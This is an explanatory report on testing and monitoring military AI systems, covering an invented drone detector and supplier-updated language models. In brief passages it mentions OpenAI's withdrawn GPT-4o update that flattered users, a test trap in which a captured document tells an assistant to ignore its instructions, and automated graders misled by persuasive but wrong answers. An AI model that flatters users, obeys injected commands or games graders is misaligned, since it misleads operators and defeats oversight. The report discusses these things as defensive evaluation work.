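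| Operational test | Typical operators fly realistic missions | 1,000 days | The results cover the new use or conditions well enough for commanders to decide |

The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (Manual 5000.96, 2024) sets a similar sequence. Developers run regression tests when they build the software, and test teams repeat them before release and again before delivery. Integration tests also come before release, and an operational test comes before users receive the software.

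Regression tests suit changes that should leave the model's answers exactly the same, such as a repair to the drone's map display. They are less useful after retraining, because the output is supposed to change. If a new version draws different boxes on 300 stored images, software can count the differences, but only a comparison with ground truth shows which are improvements.

Testers also need evidence that a simulator is accurate. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), an instruction on operational and live-fire tests, requires them to check simulations and quantify their uncertainty before using them in place of live data. Officials then accredit a simulator for a particular use and part of the operating envelope, so a simulator accredited for deserts in daylight provides little evidence of how a drone will perform in snow. Suppose the drone's simulator has usually been within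 four percentage points of live results. A simulated recall of 91 per cent would be good evidence that the drone meets its 85 per cent requirement, but 87 per cent would not.

The instruction gives several reasons for a follow-on operational test: a modification, an observed decline in performance, or a new environment, mission, threat or target. The test can be much smaller than the original. For example, if the only doubt is about how the system performs in the desert, operators can limit the test flights to desert conditions.

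Testers don't have to go through the levels in order. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a study for the operational test director, notes that testers may return to system tests without first repeating extensive model tests. A change in the operators' workload, for example, needs a trial with operators but no new model test. But a version that fails the model test should go back to the developer before anyone books a test range.

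### Why a better average can hide harm

Suppose the developer retrains the invented drone's model, and testers run both versions on the same 1,000 vehicles. The old version finds 900 and the new one finds 920, so recall rises from 90 to 92 per cent. The new version finds 60 vehicles that the old one missed, but misses 40 that the old one found.

Because both versions saw the same vehicles, testers should use a *paired* comparison, which counts only the vehicles on which the versions disagree. If the two were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a coin. The exact test, a form of McNemar's test, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in either direction:

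p = 2 × [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] ÷ 2¹⁰⁰ = 0.057

C(100, 60) is the number of ways to choose 60 items from 100. The result is just above the usual 0.05 limit, so it is moderate evidence that the new version is better on average. This is weaker evidence than many people would expect from 20 extra vehicles in a test of 1,000. If the new version had found 20 more vehicles and lost none, the average improvement would have been the same, but p would have been 0.000002. The programme therefore needs the result for each vehicle under both versions, because the two totals would be the same in both cases.

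The 40 losses also need inspection by condition, whatever the p-value. They might have occurred as follows.

| Terrain | Vehicles | Old hits | Misses fixed | Detections lost | New hits | Old recall | New recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 700 | 658 | 36 | 8 | 686 | 94% | 98% |
| Urban | 200 | 176 | 18 | 6 | 188 | 88% | 94% |
| Desert | 100 | 66 | 6 | 26 | 46 | 66% | 46% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 60 | 40 | 920 | 90% | 92% |

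The new version is better in two types of terrain but much worse in the third, the desert. The paired test for the desert gives p = 0.0005, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop there. Although the update raised the overall score, it would lower expected recall from 79 to 71 per cent for the unit that now meets half of its vehicles in the desert.

Losses can be grouped by position in the picture and type of vehicle as well as by terrain. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, built an example system that finds people and vehicles in drone video. They mapped its missed and incorrect detections and found most of them near the edges of the picture. The type of vehicle matters because losing 40 parked lorries is less serious than losing 40 missile launchers.

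But analysts who try enough groupings will find one that looks bad by chance, just as a programme that runs enough drift checks will get a false alarm. Before it sees the results, the programme should name the few conditions that can block an update. An unexpected cluster of errors outside those conditions is a reason to test the model on more vehicles of that kind before deciding on the update.

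Some losses may come from the randomness of training rather than the new images. The developer can estimate how many by training two models on identical data and counting the cases where they disagree. Losses caused by randomness still matter, because the unit will receive this particular model.

In the example, the developer could add desert images and retrain the model. If temperate units urgently needed the improvement, the programme could send them the new version and keep the old one on drones in the desert. It would then have to maintain and monitor both versions, and make sure that any drone moved between theatres had the right one.

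### How many trials the answer needs

The number of test cases depends on the claim. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e* at 95 per cent confidence, testers need about:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

For a desert recall near 66 per cent and a margin of five points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 0.0025, or about 345 vehicles. The original test had 100. The formula applies to independent vehicles. If they came in groups of four with the moderate correlation used earlier for convoys, the testers would need about 655.

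A sample large enough to estimate recall to within five points is too small to detect a five-point fall reliably. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 66 to 61 per cent, testers would need about 1,450 vehicles for each version if they used separate groups. A paired comparison needs far fewer because it tests both versions on the same images, easy and difficult. About 470 vehicles would be enough if the two versions disagreed on 15 per cent of them. This is a strong reason to keep the test images and a working copy of every old version of the model.

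Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the programme wants to show that the drone fails to fly home after losing its radio link in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials:

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

Testers who see no failures in 299 trials can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the target failure rate gives roughly the number of failure-free trials needed.

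At 20 minutes a trial, 299 trials take about 100 hours of flying and 2,995 take about 1,000. Both demonstrations also require zero failures. Testers could allow one failure, but they would then need 473 trials to support the 1 per cent claim, and they would have to decide this before testing begins.

A good system can easily fail this kind of test. If the drone's true failure rate were 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, it would still have a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Programmes that need to show very low failure rates will usually have to combine live trials with simulation and evidence about the design, such as a separate flight computer that takes over when the link fails.

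The trials must also resemble the conditions in the claim. Three hundred flights home on calm days provide little evidence about performance in storms or under jamming, even if the confidence level is high.

### Reusing results from an earlier version

Testing each version without using results from its predecessor would waste information. *Bayesian* methods start with a *prior*, which describes the values that earlier evidence makes plausible, and update it with new results. The Department of Defense's instruction calls improved sequential testing with "Bayesian or similar inference methods" critical to planning and analysing tests. Freeman and colleagues developed Bayesian approaches that combine results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests with results from simulation.

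The main difficulty is deciding how much an old result should count. The *power prior*, a common method in medical trials, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

updated belief ∝ likelihood of new data × (likelihood of old data)ᵃ × initial prior

Testers multiply the numbers of old hits and misses by *a* and add them to the new numbers. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) shows that the old data then count as *a* times the original number of cases.

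Suppose the old version of the drone's model found 66 of 100 desert vehicles, and testers try the new version on 50 others. The table gives the new version's estimated recall, with a 95 per cent interval, for two possible results. The calculation starts with one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to represent having no earlier evidence.

| Weight *a* | Old vehicles carried over | New version finds 33 of 50 | New version finds 23 of 50 |
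|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65% (52 to 78) | 46% (33 to 60) |
| 0.3 | 30 | 66% (55 to 75) | 53% (43 to 64) |
| 1 | 100 | 66% (58 to 73) | 59% (51 to 67) |

Full reuse narrows the interval from 26 points to 15 without extra flying when the new results agree with the old ones, but it hides much of the decline when the new version is worse. The interval in the bottom right cell still includes the old recall of 66 per cent but excludes the 46 per cent that testers just observed.

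*A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes two usual ways to choose the weight. Experts can set it in advance, or a formula can reduce it when old and new data conflict. Different formulas can produce different weights. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) applied two of them to a diagnostic test for premature birth, and one gave the earlier data very little weight while the other gave it a moderate amount. With only 50 new vehicles, a formula may also miss a real conflict.

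A programme with a history of updates has a better guide. Suppose desert recall has typically moved by about eight percentage points from one version to the next, in either direction. If *s* is that typical change and *n* is the number of old vehicles, the old result is worth roughly this many new ones:

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *s*²] = 0.2244 ÷ (0.002244 + 0.0064) = 26

This corresponds to a weight of 0.26. Even if the testers had flown the old version over 10,000 desert vehicles, the result would be worth only about 35 vehicles, because a larger old test doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what retraining did. A programme that has retrained its model only three or four times will have a poor estimate of *s* and should use a lower weight.

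The weight that earlier test results deserve also differs between claims. Results for the flight home could keep nearly full weight after retraining if the navigation software is separate from the model. Results for recall in the desert should get little or no weight if the developer changed the desert training images. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental tests warns that rapid configuration changes undermine generalising from particular tests. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) similarly warns that historical data may no longer describe a system after an organisation alters it in response to a security threat.

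Reusing old results can also lead the programme to accept a bad version. Suppose it accepts a model if its desert recall is at least 60 per cent. If testers use only 50 new vehicles, the model must find at least 30. If they pool these with the old 66 hits in 100, it needs only 24, because 90 ÷ 150 is 60 per cent. A version with a true recall of 50 per cent would pass about 10 per cent of the time on the new vehicles alone, and about 66 per cent of the time on the pooled results.

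*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) stresses that the error rates of such designs depend on both the earlier data and the weight given to them. A supplier who says a Bayesian test needs half as many flights should therefore state how often the test would pass a bad model. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) requires a method that borrows old data to beat a conventional test with the same actual false-positive rate, which makes the comparison fair.

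Testers who run both versions on the same 100 vehicles can't combine the results as if they came from 200 vehicles; they need the paired comparison. They also need to choose the weight before seeing the new results, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the answer they want. As another safeguard, the department's instruction requires testers to review whether later hardware or software changes have affected data they previously accepted. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a question-and-answer page from the operational test director's office (DOT&E), also says that statistical methods should bring in relevant information while reducing the risk of bias.

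### How a test dataset wears out

A withheld dataset becomes less useful each time its results influence the next version. Suppose testers show the developer the 40 images behind the lost detections. The developer trains the next version on them, and it finds all 40 vehicles but performs the same on the other 960 images. Its score rises from 92 to 96 per cent, but its recall on fresh images from the same conditions might still be 92 per cent.

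The same thing happens more slowly if testers report only scores, because a developer who keeps the best-scoring version each time is selecting partly for luck, as in the earlier example of 20 versions. The dataset that testers share with developers is therefore likely to wear out fastest, especially since the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 describes repeating a model's training and checks until it reaches its required performance.

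Adding new cases helps, but testers have to score them separately to see whether scores on the old ones have become too high. If a model finds 95 per cent of the vehicles in the old dataset and 90 per cent of 300 fresh ones in the same conditions, the gap is too large to put down to chance. Either the old score had become too high or the fresh images are harder in some way that nobody recorded. To help tell which, testers can run both sets through an old version of the model, saved before the developer received any results. If it also does worse on the fresh images, they are probably harder.

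For the invented drone, testers could use one part of the independent dataset for monthly decisions and hold back another part until an operational test or a disputed update. They should log every use of the data and replace some of the monthly part each year. They should also give the developer only as much detail as it needs to repair faults, though a result of "fail" alone is too little.

### The dispute over continuous operational testing

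Pentagon policy calls for testing throughout a system's service life. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires operational tests to "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and to continue once the system is in service. A department instruction issued the same day in December 2024 calls for "more dynamic" follow-on tests of systems that change quickly, including AI. The research and engineering office, USD(R&E), also favours repeated testing that continues after fielding.

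Sixteen months earlier, *Test Design Policies and Practices* (Beyrodt, 2023), a slide presentation by a test design director, had taken a sharply different view. One line called continuous operational testing of a system with AI "not executable". The same slide placed regression tests of AI in follow-on operational tests. It gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether Beyrodt was thinking of money, staff, test ranges or something more basic.

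Timing alone gives his view some support. Suppose the drone's developer releases a version every month, and a follow-on test takes 12 weeks to plan, fly and report. When the report on version 5 arrives, units will be using version 8. Programmes on the operational test director's oversight list must also submit their final test plans at least 30 days before a test begins, unless the parties agree on another timetable, and can't start testing until the director approves.

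On the other hand, waiting for the next follow-on test could leave a fleet with untested versions for a year. Some programmes might never have one, because the instruction makes exceptions for urgent purchases and for the "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping and fielding. A programme in a hurry to field AI may well choose one of these routes. The new policies also aren't retroactive, according to DOT&E's page, and apply to new programmes and those that update their test plans.

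Much of the dispute depends on what "continuous" means. No programme could send typical operators to a test range for every monthly release, and the policy doesn't clearly require it. Automated tests and model tests can keep up with monthly releases, but operational tests would remain separate events. The Department of Defense's software manual removes some of the paperwork by letting testers write one plan for each type of test and reuse it for every iteration.

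The programme then needs a rule for the versions between those events. It could compare each one with the last version that passed an operational test and set limits on how far recall, false detections and operators' workload may change. A version outside the limits would wait for a new operational test. This seems to fit the policy better than testing every version in the field or relying on model tests indefinitely, but it assumes that model tests can predict how operators will perform. Each operational test should therefore evaluate the drone and check whether the model tests correctly predicted the operators' performance.

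Central oversight can end even when testing continues. DOT&E's page says that programmes can leave the oversight list, but that the office may keep AI programmes on it until their process for testing updates "is proven".

### Paying for test teams and facilities

Test teams tend to break up after fielding. The testers join other programmes, the instruments go back to the range, and the labelling contract ends. A programme that then needs an urgent re-test may spend months rebuilding what it had. In their summary of Air Force testing, the National Academies credit sustained funding, dedicated organisations, trained staff and test infrastructure. Keeping these in place between tests costs money.

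With the made-up staff times from the first table, the drone's programme could plan a year of 12 regression tests, 12 model tests, 4 integration tests, 4 rounds of simulation and 1 operational test:

12 × 1 + 12 × 10 + 4 × 20 + 4 × 40 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,372 staff days

At 220 working days a year, that is about six full-time people. Running all five levels on every monthly version would take 12,852 days, or 58 people. The smaller plan still needs more than six people, because the operational test might occupy 40 people for five weeks. Most of the 40 would have to come from the operational test agency and units that have other work.

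The rules require programmes to budget for some of this. Under the department's instruction, programme managers must confirm a budget and schedule for testing across the life cycle, and the software manual requires them to budget for test tools, automated scripts and their maintenance. But the manual requires operational test agencies to place people and tools inside the development process only "as resources allow". Doing so would let the agencies keep pace with monthly updates, so a shortage of testers could turn continuous testing into occasional testing even if the policy stayed the same.

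Budgets may also start too low. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Tate and Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses argued that standard estimates would always understate the cost and time of developing autonomous systems, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds of diagnosis and redesign they will need. They also found existing test resources insufficient, and that gap may not have closed since. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

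Sharing tools, data and exercises reduces the cost of testing. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the department supply common, validated simulation tools so that programmes don't each build their own. Tate and Sparrow advise programmes to archive more data from the initial operational test, which makes later regression tests cheaper. In its instruction, the department tells testers to make the most of training and military exercises. An exercise suits the drone well because the opposing force has an incentive to hide its vehicles, and trackers can record where they were. But the exercise's commander will have other priorities and may not send vehicles into the terrain the testers need.

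A programme that still can't do enough testing can update less often. Releasing a new version of the drone's model every three months instead of every month would cut model tests from 12 to 4 a year and give testers longer to examine each version. Units would wait longer for improvements, so the programme would need a faster route for urgent changes, such as a response to new camouflage, and would need to keep test staff and range time in reserve for them.

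## Monitoring general-purpose models that suppliers update

The methods described so far require a programme to know when its model changes and to count the model's errors by checking its outputs against correct answers. A programme may not be able to do either when its military system uses a *language model*, a machine-learning model trained on huge amounts of text to write a response to almost any request. Language models are a form of *generative AI*, software that produces text, images or other content. Outside companies build the most capable language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, and regularly replace them with new versions.

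### How a language model differs from a vehicle detector

Suppose the unit that flies the invented drone also buys a language model to help its analysts. Every morning the model reads the drone's detections, the patrol reports and a map database, and writes a one-page summary of the night. Analysts can also ask it questions, such as which roads carried the most traffic.

The developer of the vehicle detector delivers a file that the programme can store and rerun. The supplier of a language model often keeps the weights, and customers send requests to computers that the supplier or a cloud company runs. If a customer requests the model by a general name, the supplier can make that name refer to a new version without any change to the customer's software. A customer with a copy on its own network avoids this but still depends on the supplier for the next version.

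The assistant's tasks are also open-ended. An analyst may ask it to translate a letter and then compare two convoy routes, so its operating envelope is much harder to define than the detector's. Most of its tasks have no single correct answer. Two good summaries may have no sentence in common, and a summary in which every sentence is true may still be useless because it omits the only convoy in the source material. The model's word choice is also partly random, so it may answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next.

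Its behaviour depends on much more than the weights.

| Part | Who can change it | Possible effect on the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier | Summaries read better but omit uncertain detections |
| Standing instructions (the *system prompt*) | Programme or integrator | An order to be brief removes warnings about fog |
| Randomness setting | Programme or cloud company | Answers vary more from one run to the next |
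| Content filters | Supplier or programme | The assistant refuses to summarise reports about explosives |
| Document store | Any unit that adds files | Searches return an outdated map first |
| Connected tools | Owner of each tool | A database starts to give distances in miles instead of kilometres |

A programme that tracks only the model's version would miss most of these changes.

In a civilian case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a harmful update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users. The company later said that its automated evaluations had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

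Little public evidence shows how much successive versions of a model differ at military tasks. Figures for different models give some idea of the risk in switching. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a test of how often models invent facts. Leading models invented facts on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions, and on up to 94 per cent of questions about things that don't exist. Two versions of one model would probably differ less than different models do, but a programme can't know without testing them.

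### What the test rules leave out

Paragraph 1.1.b of the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore requires a monitoring plan for the hypothetical drone's detector but not for the assistant. If the assistant bases its summary on the detector's output, the manual covers the detection but not the summary, which is all the analyst sees.

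The exclusion doesn't cancel the department's general instruction on operational tests, or Directive 3000.09 if the model is part of a weapon. Programmes can also follow the manual voluntarily. Its provisions for withholding test data, recording model versions and returning to an earlier version suit language models well. It also lists hallucinations (invented facts) among the problems that test planners must consider.

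Congress and the White House have since set requirements that cover language models, but they mostly call for procedures that have not yet been written. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027, including performance standards, test procedures and time periods for validating models. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major, so an assistant with 100 users would be exempt even if it helped to choose targets. The same act directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, according to Lawfare.

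The White House's June 2026 memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent suppliers from silently replacing a model's weights. But the memorandum doesn't define "materially", and a supplier might consider a new content filter too minor to report. Officials also need test results to decide sensibly whether to approve a change.

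Two bills would add more. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for a registry of the version history and performance of models on the department's shared AI platforms. It would also extend policy to AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, and require criteria for fielding such systems quickly after material changes to models, data or operational context. Those criteria would fill much of the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves for software not attached to a weapon. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026) describes a separate proposal for reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors whose models are in use.

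### The 30-day target

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a much faster timetable for deployment. He wrote in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's secondary name, that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made the ability to meet that schedule a primary criterion for future purchases.

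Kane and Chaudhry describe this as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days. But the wording only requires the department to be able to deploy a model in that time, and doesn't order every programme to switch. In practice, the pressure to switch may still be strong. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas with blockers to eliminate, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board may be able to waive many of the duties in Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09, because both are internal policy. It could not waive Section 1533, which is law, but the framework under that section isn't due until almost 17 months after the strategy.

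The number of releases also matters. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026 the department increased the number of suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released a model every three months, the department would receive 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. A 12-week follow-on operational test, like the one in the earlier drone example, could not keep up with even one supplier on a 30-day timetable.

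The department could meet the target by making a new model available on its shared platforms within 30 days, while keeping the old one for programmes that haven't finished testing. An office that uses the model to draft letters might switch on the first day, while a targeting team might wait for a full comparison. Contracts would have to require suppliers to keep old versions running for an agreed period, perhaps six months. The strategy's demand for modular designs would help, since a system that can easily accept a new model can usually go back to the old one.

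### The case for speed and the case for more testing

An old model also makes mistakes, and operators have to keep working with them while a better model is delayed. Hegseth argues that models are improving quickly, that rivals are adopting them too, and that the department will learn fastest by giving models to operators and collecting feedback within days. Some failures appear only in real use, and no private test set will contain every question that soldiers ask.

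But feedback is a weak substitute for testing when users can't see the errors. An analyst who reads a fluent summary of the night's traffic has no reason to complain about a convoy it leaves out. The approach has also produced few public results so far. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not commented on their status.

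They support removing old barriers but argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model if nobody has mapped its failures. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more basic objection in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, arguing that tests and risk assessments normally take much longer than the department's contracts for commercial models allow. She also points out that the department had recently cut the operational test director's office in half.

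Which side is right depends partly on how long a test takes. Suppose the invented assistant answers 1,000 requests a day and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. A new version arrives every 30 days. Three times in four it lowers the error rate to 5 per cent, and one time in four it raises it to 15 per cent. For simplicity, the comparison is always with the 10 per cent rate. A good update then avoids 50 errors a day, and a bad one adds 50. If the unit installs every version at once, the average number of errors it avoids in 30 days is:

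0.75 × 1,500 − 0.25 × 1,500 = 750

If it first spends seven days on a test that identifies every bad version, it avoids:

0.75 × 50 × 23 = 863

The test is worth the delay if it takes less than ten days. With a longer test, the improvement lost by waiting outweighs the harm avoided. But new errors may do more harm than familiar ones, because users haven't learned to look for them. If each error from a bad update does three times as much harm, installing updates immediately has no net benefit on average, and any test that finishes within the 30 days is worthwhile. Real tests are less reliable than this one, and the unit might notice a bad update before the month ended. Even so, programmes have good reason to prepare short tests in advance and to keep longer ones for new uses and for decisions about force.

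The department may not have enough people to do this. According to GAO, the department's Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and for streamlining policy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. The department also lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

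### How to compare two versions

A programme could test a new version of the invented assistant in six steps:

1. Fix the version in use, so that nothing changes until the programme agrees.
2. Keep a private set of tasks from the real mission.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks.
4. Have experts grade a sample of the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
5. Check any automated grader against the experts.
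6. Log every use of a tool.

To fix the version, the programme requests an exact release instead of a general model name and records the system prompt, settings, tools and documents used with it. If the supplier won't share the weights, the programme can't use a hash of the file to check for changes, but it can run the same 50 questions every night and compare the results with earlier ones. Individual answers will vary, but a sudden rise in refusals, answer length or errors would suggest that something had changed.

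The private set might contain 300 tasks, of which 200 are ordinary, 60 are difficult and 40 are traps. In one trap, the documents do not contain the answer, and the assistant should say so. In another, a captured document includes a command to ignore the assistant's instructions. As with the drone's independent test dataset, the developer must not have access to the tasks, so the programme should run them where the supplier can't store the requests.

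Grading is more consistent when an expert answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist for each task than when the expert gives a mark out of ten for quality. For one morning's summary, the expert checks that the answer mentions the nine-vehicle convoy, gives its direction, warns that fog made the count uncertain and includes no vehicle that is absent from the records. A single error, such as an invented vehicle, can be serious enough to fail the whole answer.

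Both versions should receive identical copies of the documents and tools. If each runs every task three times, the programme gets 1,800 answers. Testers can use the paired comparison from the previous section, but they should treat the three runs of a task as a group, because a model that gets a task wrong once will often get it wrong again. Before rejecting the new version, the programme should also try it with a revised system prompt, since instructions written for the old model may not suit the new one. It should record this as a test of a new combination of model and prompt.

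At ten minutes an answer, grading all 1,800 would take 300 hours, or ten working days for five experts grading six hours a day. A second language model could apply the checklists much faster. The experts could then grade 400 answers in just over two days to check whether the automated grader is reliable. The table gives made-up results for 200 answers from each version.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
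|---|---|---|
| Answers the experts accept | 180 (90%) | 168 (84%) |
| Answers the grader accepts | 180 (90%) | 184 (92%) |
| Grader and experts agree | 96% | 90% |
| Bad answers that the grader rejects | 16 of 20 | 14 of 32 |

The grader's marks match the experts' on 93 per cent of all the answers, but it ranks the two versions in the wrong order. The new version's answers may be more persuasive, which would make their mistakes harder for the grader to detect. A programme that had checked the grader only on the old version would have installed the new one. The six-point gap in the experts' marks could be partly due to chance in samples of this size, so the experts should grade more answers before a final decision.

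The programme can also correct the grader's score, as in the earlier example of a large model reviewing drone video. If the grader accepts 91 per cent of all 900 answers from the new version, but its acceptance rate was eight points too high on the random sample that experts graded, the corrected estimate is 83 per cent. Experts have to grade a new sample for every version because the grader's error can change between versions, as it did here from zero points for the old version to eight for the new one.

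Tool logs can reveal a change that doesn't show in the test scores. Suppose the old version opened the patrol reports in 290 of the 300 tasks on its first run, and the new one opened them in 210. Their scores might still be similar because the patrol reports in the test set rarely contradicted the drone. In the field, the new version would more often miss a report that a supposed tank was a tractor. The log should record each request to a tool, the data that came back and any action that followed. During tests, the assistant should use copies of the tools, so that if a new version unexpectedly sends a message, it doesn't reach a real unit.

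After installation, experts should keep grading a random sample of real answers, for the same reason people label random video from the drone. Analysts will ask about new subjects over time, so the programme should add some of those questions to the private set and score them separately, as with new cases in the drone's test dataset.

### The Pentagon's request for a testing system

The Pentagon has asked industry for tools to do much of this. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) describes a government search for a way to test new AI models as companies release them. The request came in a solicitation called MYSTIC DEPOT, from the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reports that the unit released it on 11 March 2026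 and asked for responses by 24 March.

An *evaluation harness* is software that gives different models the same tasks, then records and scores the results. The solicitation, as quoted by DefenseScoop, asks for one that can assess "any AI system against government-defined criteria", whichever company built it. The harness has to work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection. It should test new models automatically, simulate poor communications and try hostile prompts.

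The solicitation also asks for interfaces that let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. If analysts find 90 per cent of important events alone but only 85 per cent with the invented assistant, because they stop reading the original reports, the unit would be better off without it, however well the model scores on its own.

The benchmarks must resist *gaming*, meaning attempts to score well without being good at the task. They should also distinguish different levels of performance and have baselines from open models, according to ExecutiveGov. An open model is a useful baseline because the government can keep its weights and rerun it unchanged for years, so if its score suddenly falls, somebody has probably altered the test.

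MYSTIC DEPOT is well designed for comparing models before deployment, and its requested monitoring functions could support repeated checks afterwards. But it was a request to companies, and the government may not yet have a working system. Even with a shared harness, each programme would still have to write its own mission tasks and find experts to grade them.

### Claude in the Maven system

The best-known military use of a commercial language model is Claude's role in Maven. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets for the first day of the war with Iran. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's national security uses.

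Because Maven also uses object-detection models, these figures do not measure how well Claude performed. A wrong target could result from a false detection, an old database entry, a poor summary or a person's decision. To find out which, investigators would need records from every stage, including the exact request that Claude received and the documents it used.

Most public information about control over Claude comes from a lawsuit. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over using its technology in fully autonomous weapons and possible surveillance of Americans (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). The government suggested that the company might tamper with its model during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied in a court filing that the company could disable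 Claude or "alter its functionality" once the military was running it (AI News, *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) adds that an update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider.

If this account is right, Claude's version on classified networks stays fixed until the government accepts a new one, as in the first step of the procedure above. Anthropic had an interest in making the argument, but the arrangement is plausible for a network that outsiders can't reach. It may not apply to models that the department uses through ordinary cloud services.

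The same isolation limits how much the supplier can help. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the court it has no visibility into Claude after deployment and that the Pentagon can test models beforehand. The company therefore can't notice if Claude starts to misread a new type of report, and the government and its contractors have to do that monitoring. There appears to be no public record of which versions of Claude ran in Maven during the campaign, whether anyone compared them, or what their error rates were. The department may have classified records of this.

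Replacing Claude with another company's model would require more testing than an update. Removing Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems would probably take at least three months, according to ASIS International. It quotes Defense One as reporting that operators would have to reconfigure data inputs and "re-validate" the replacements. System prompts written for Claude might work badly with another model, and the new model might use Maven's tools differently. A team could start comparing replacements immediately if it already had a private task set and graded answers from Claude. Otherwise, it would first have to establish how well Claude had worked, possibly after losing access to it.

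## Responding to an alarm and investigating an incident

When a drift test, an audit or a unit's complaint raises an alarm, the cause could be anything from a dirty lens to a new kind of camouflage, and units still have missions to fly while the programme finds out. It can work in this order:

1. Check the sensor and the data feed.
2. Confirm the problem with a small labelled sample.
3. Judge how much harm the errors could do.
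4. Choose a response and set a date to review it.

The quickest checks come first, since a technician can find a blurred camera in minutes but labelling data takes days. If errors could kill people before the checks are finished, the commander should instead restrict the system immediately and lift the restriction if the alarm proves false.

### From alarm to diagnosis

Suppose the invented surveillance drone's weekly chart gives an alarm after the fleet moves south, where half the vehicles are in the desert. A technician runs the reference sample through the drones. If the output matches the stored output, the model, settings and processor are probably unchanged. The sample bypasses the camera, so the technician also checks focus and exposure. The technician then compares video from several drones, because a bad lens affects only one drone while haze affects them all.

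Labellers then search six hours of random desert video, which takes two people about three working days, and find 60 vehicles. The model had marked 39 of them, or 65 per cent (95 per cent interval: 52 to 76 per cent). The sample is too small to reveal a slight change from the 66 per cent recall in the operational test, but it shows that desert recall is well below the required 85 per cent. The programme can therefore choose a response without waiting for a larger audit. The most likely explanation is that the model is about as weak in the desert as it always was, and the fleet now spends more time there.

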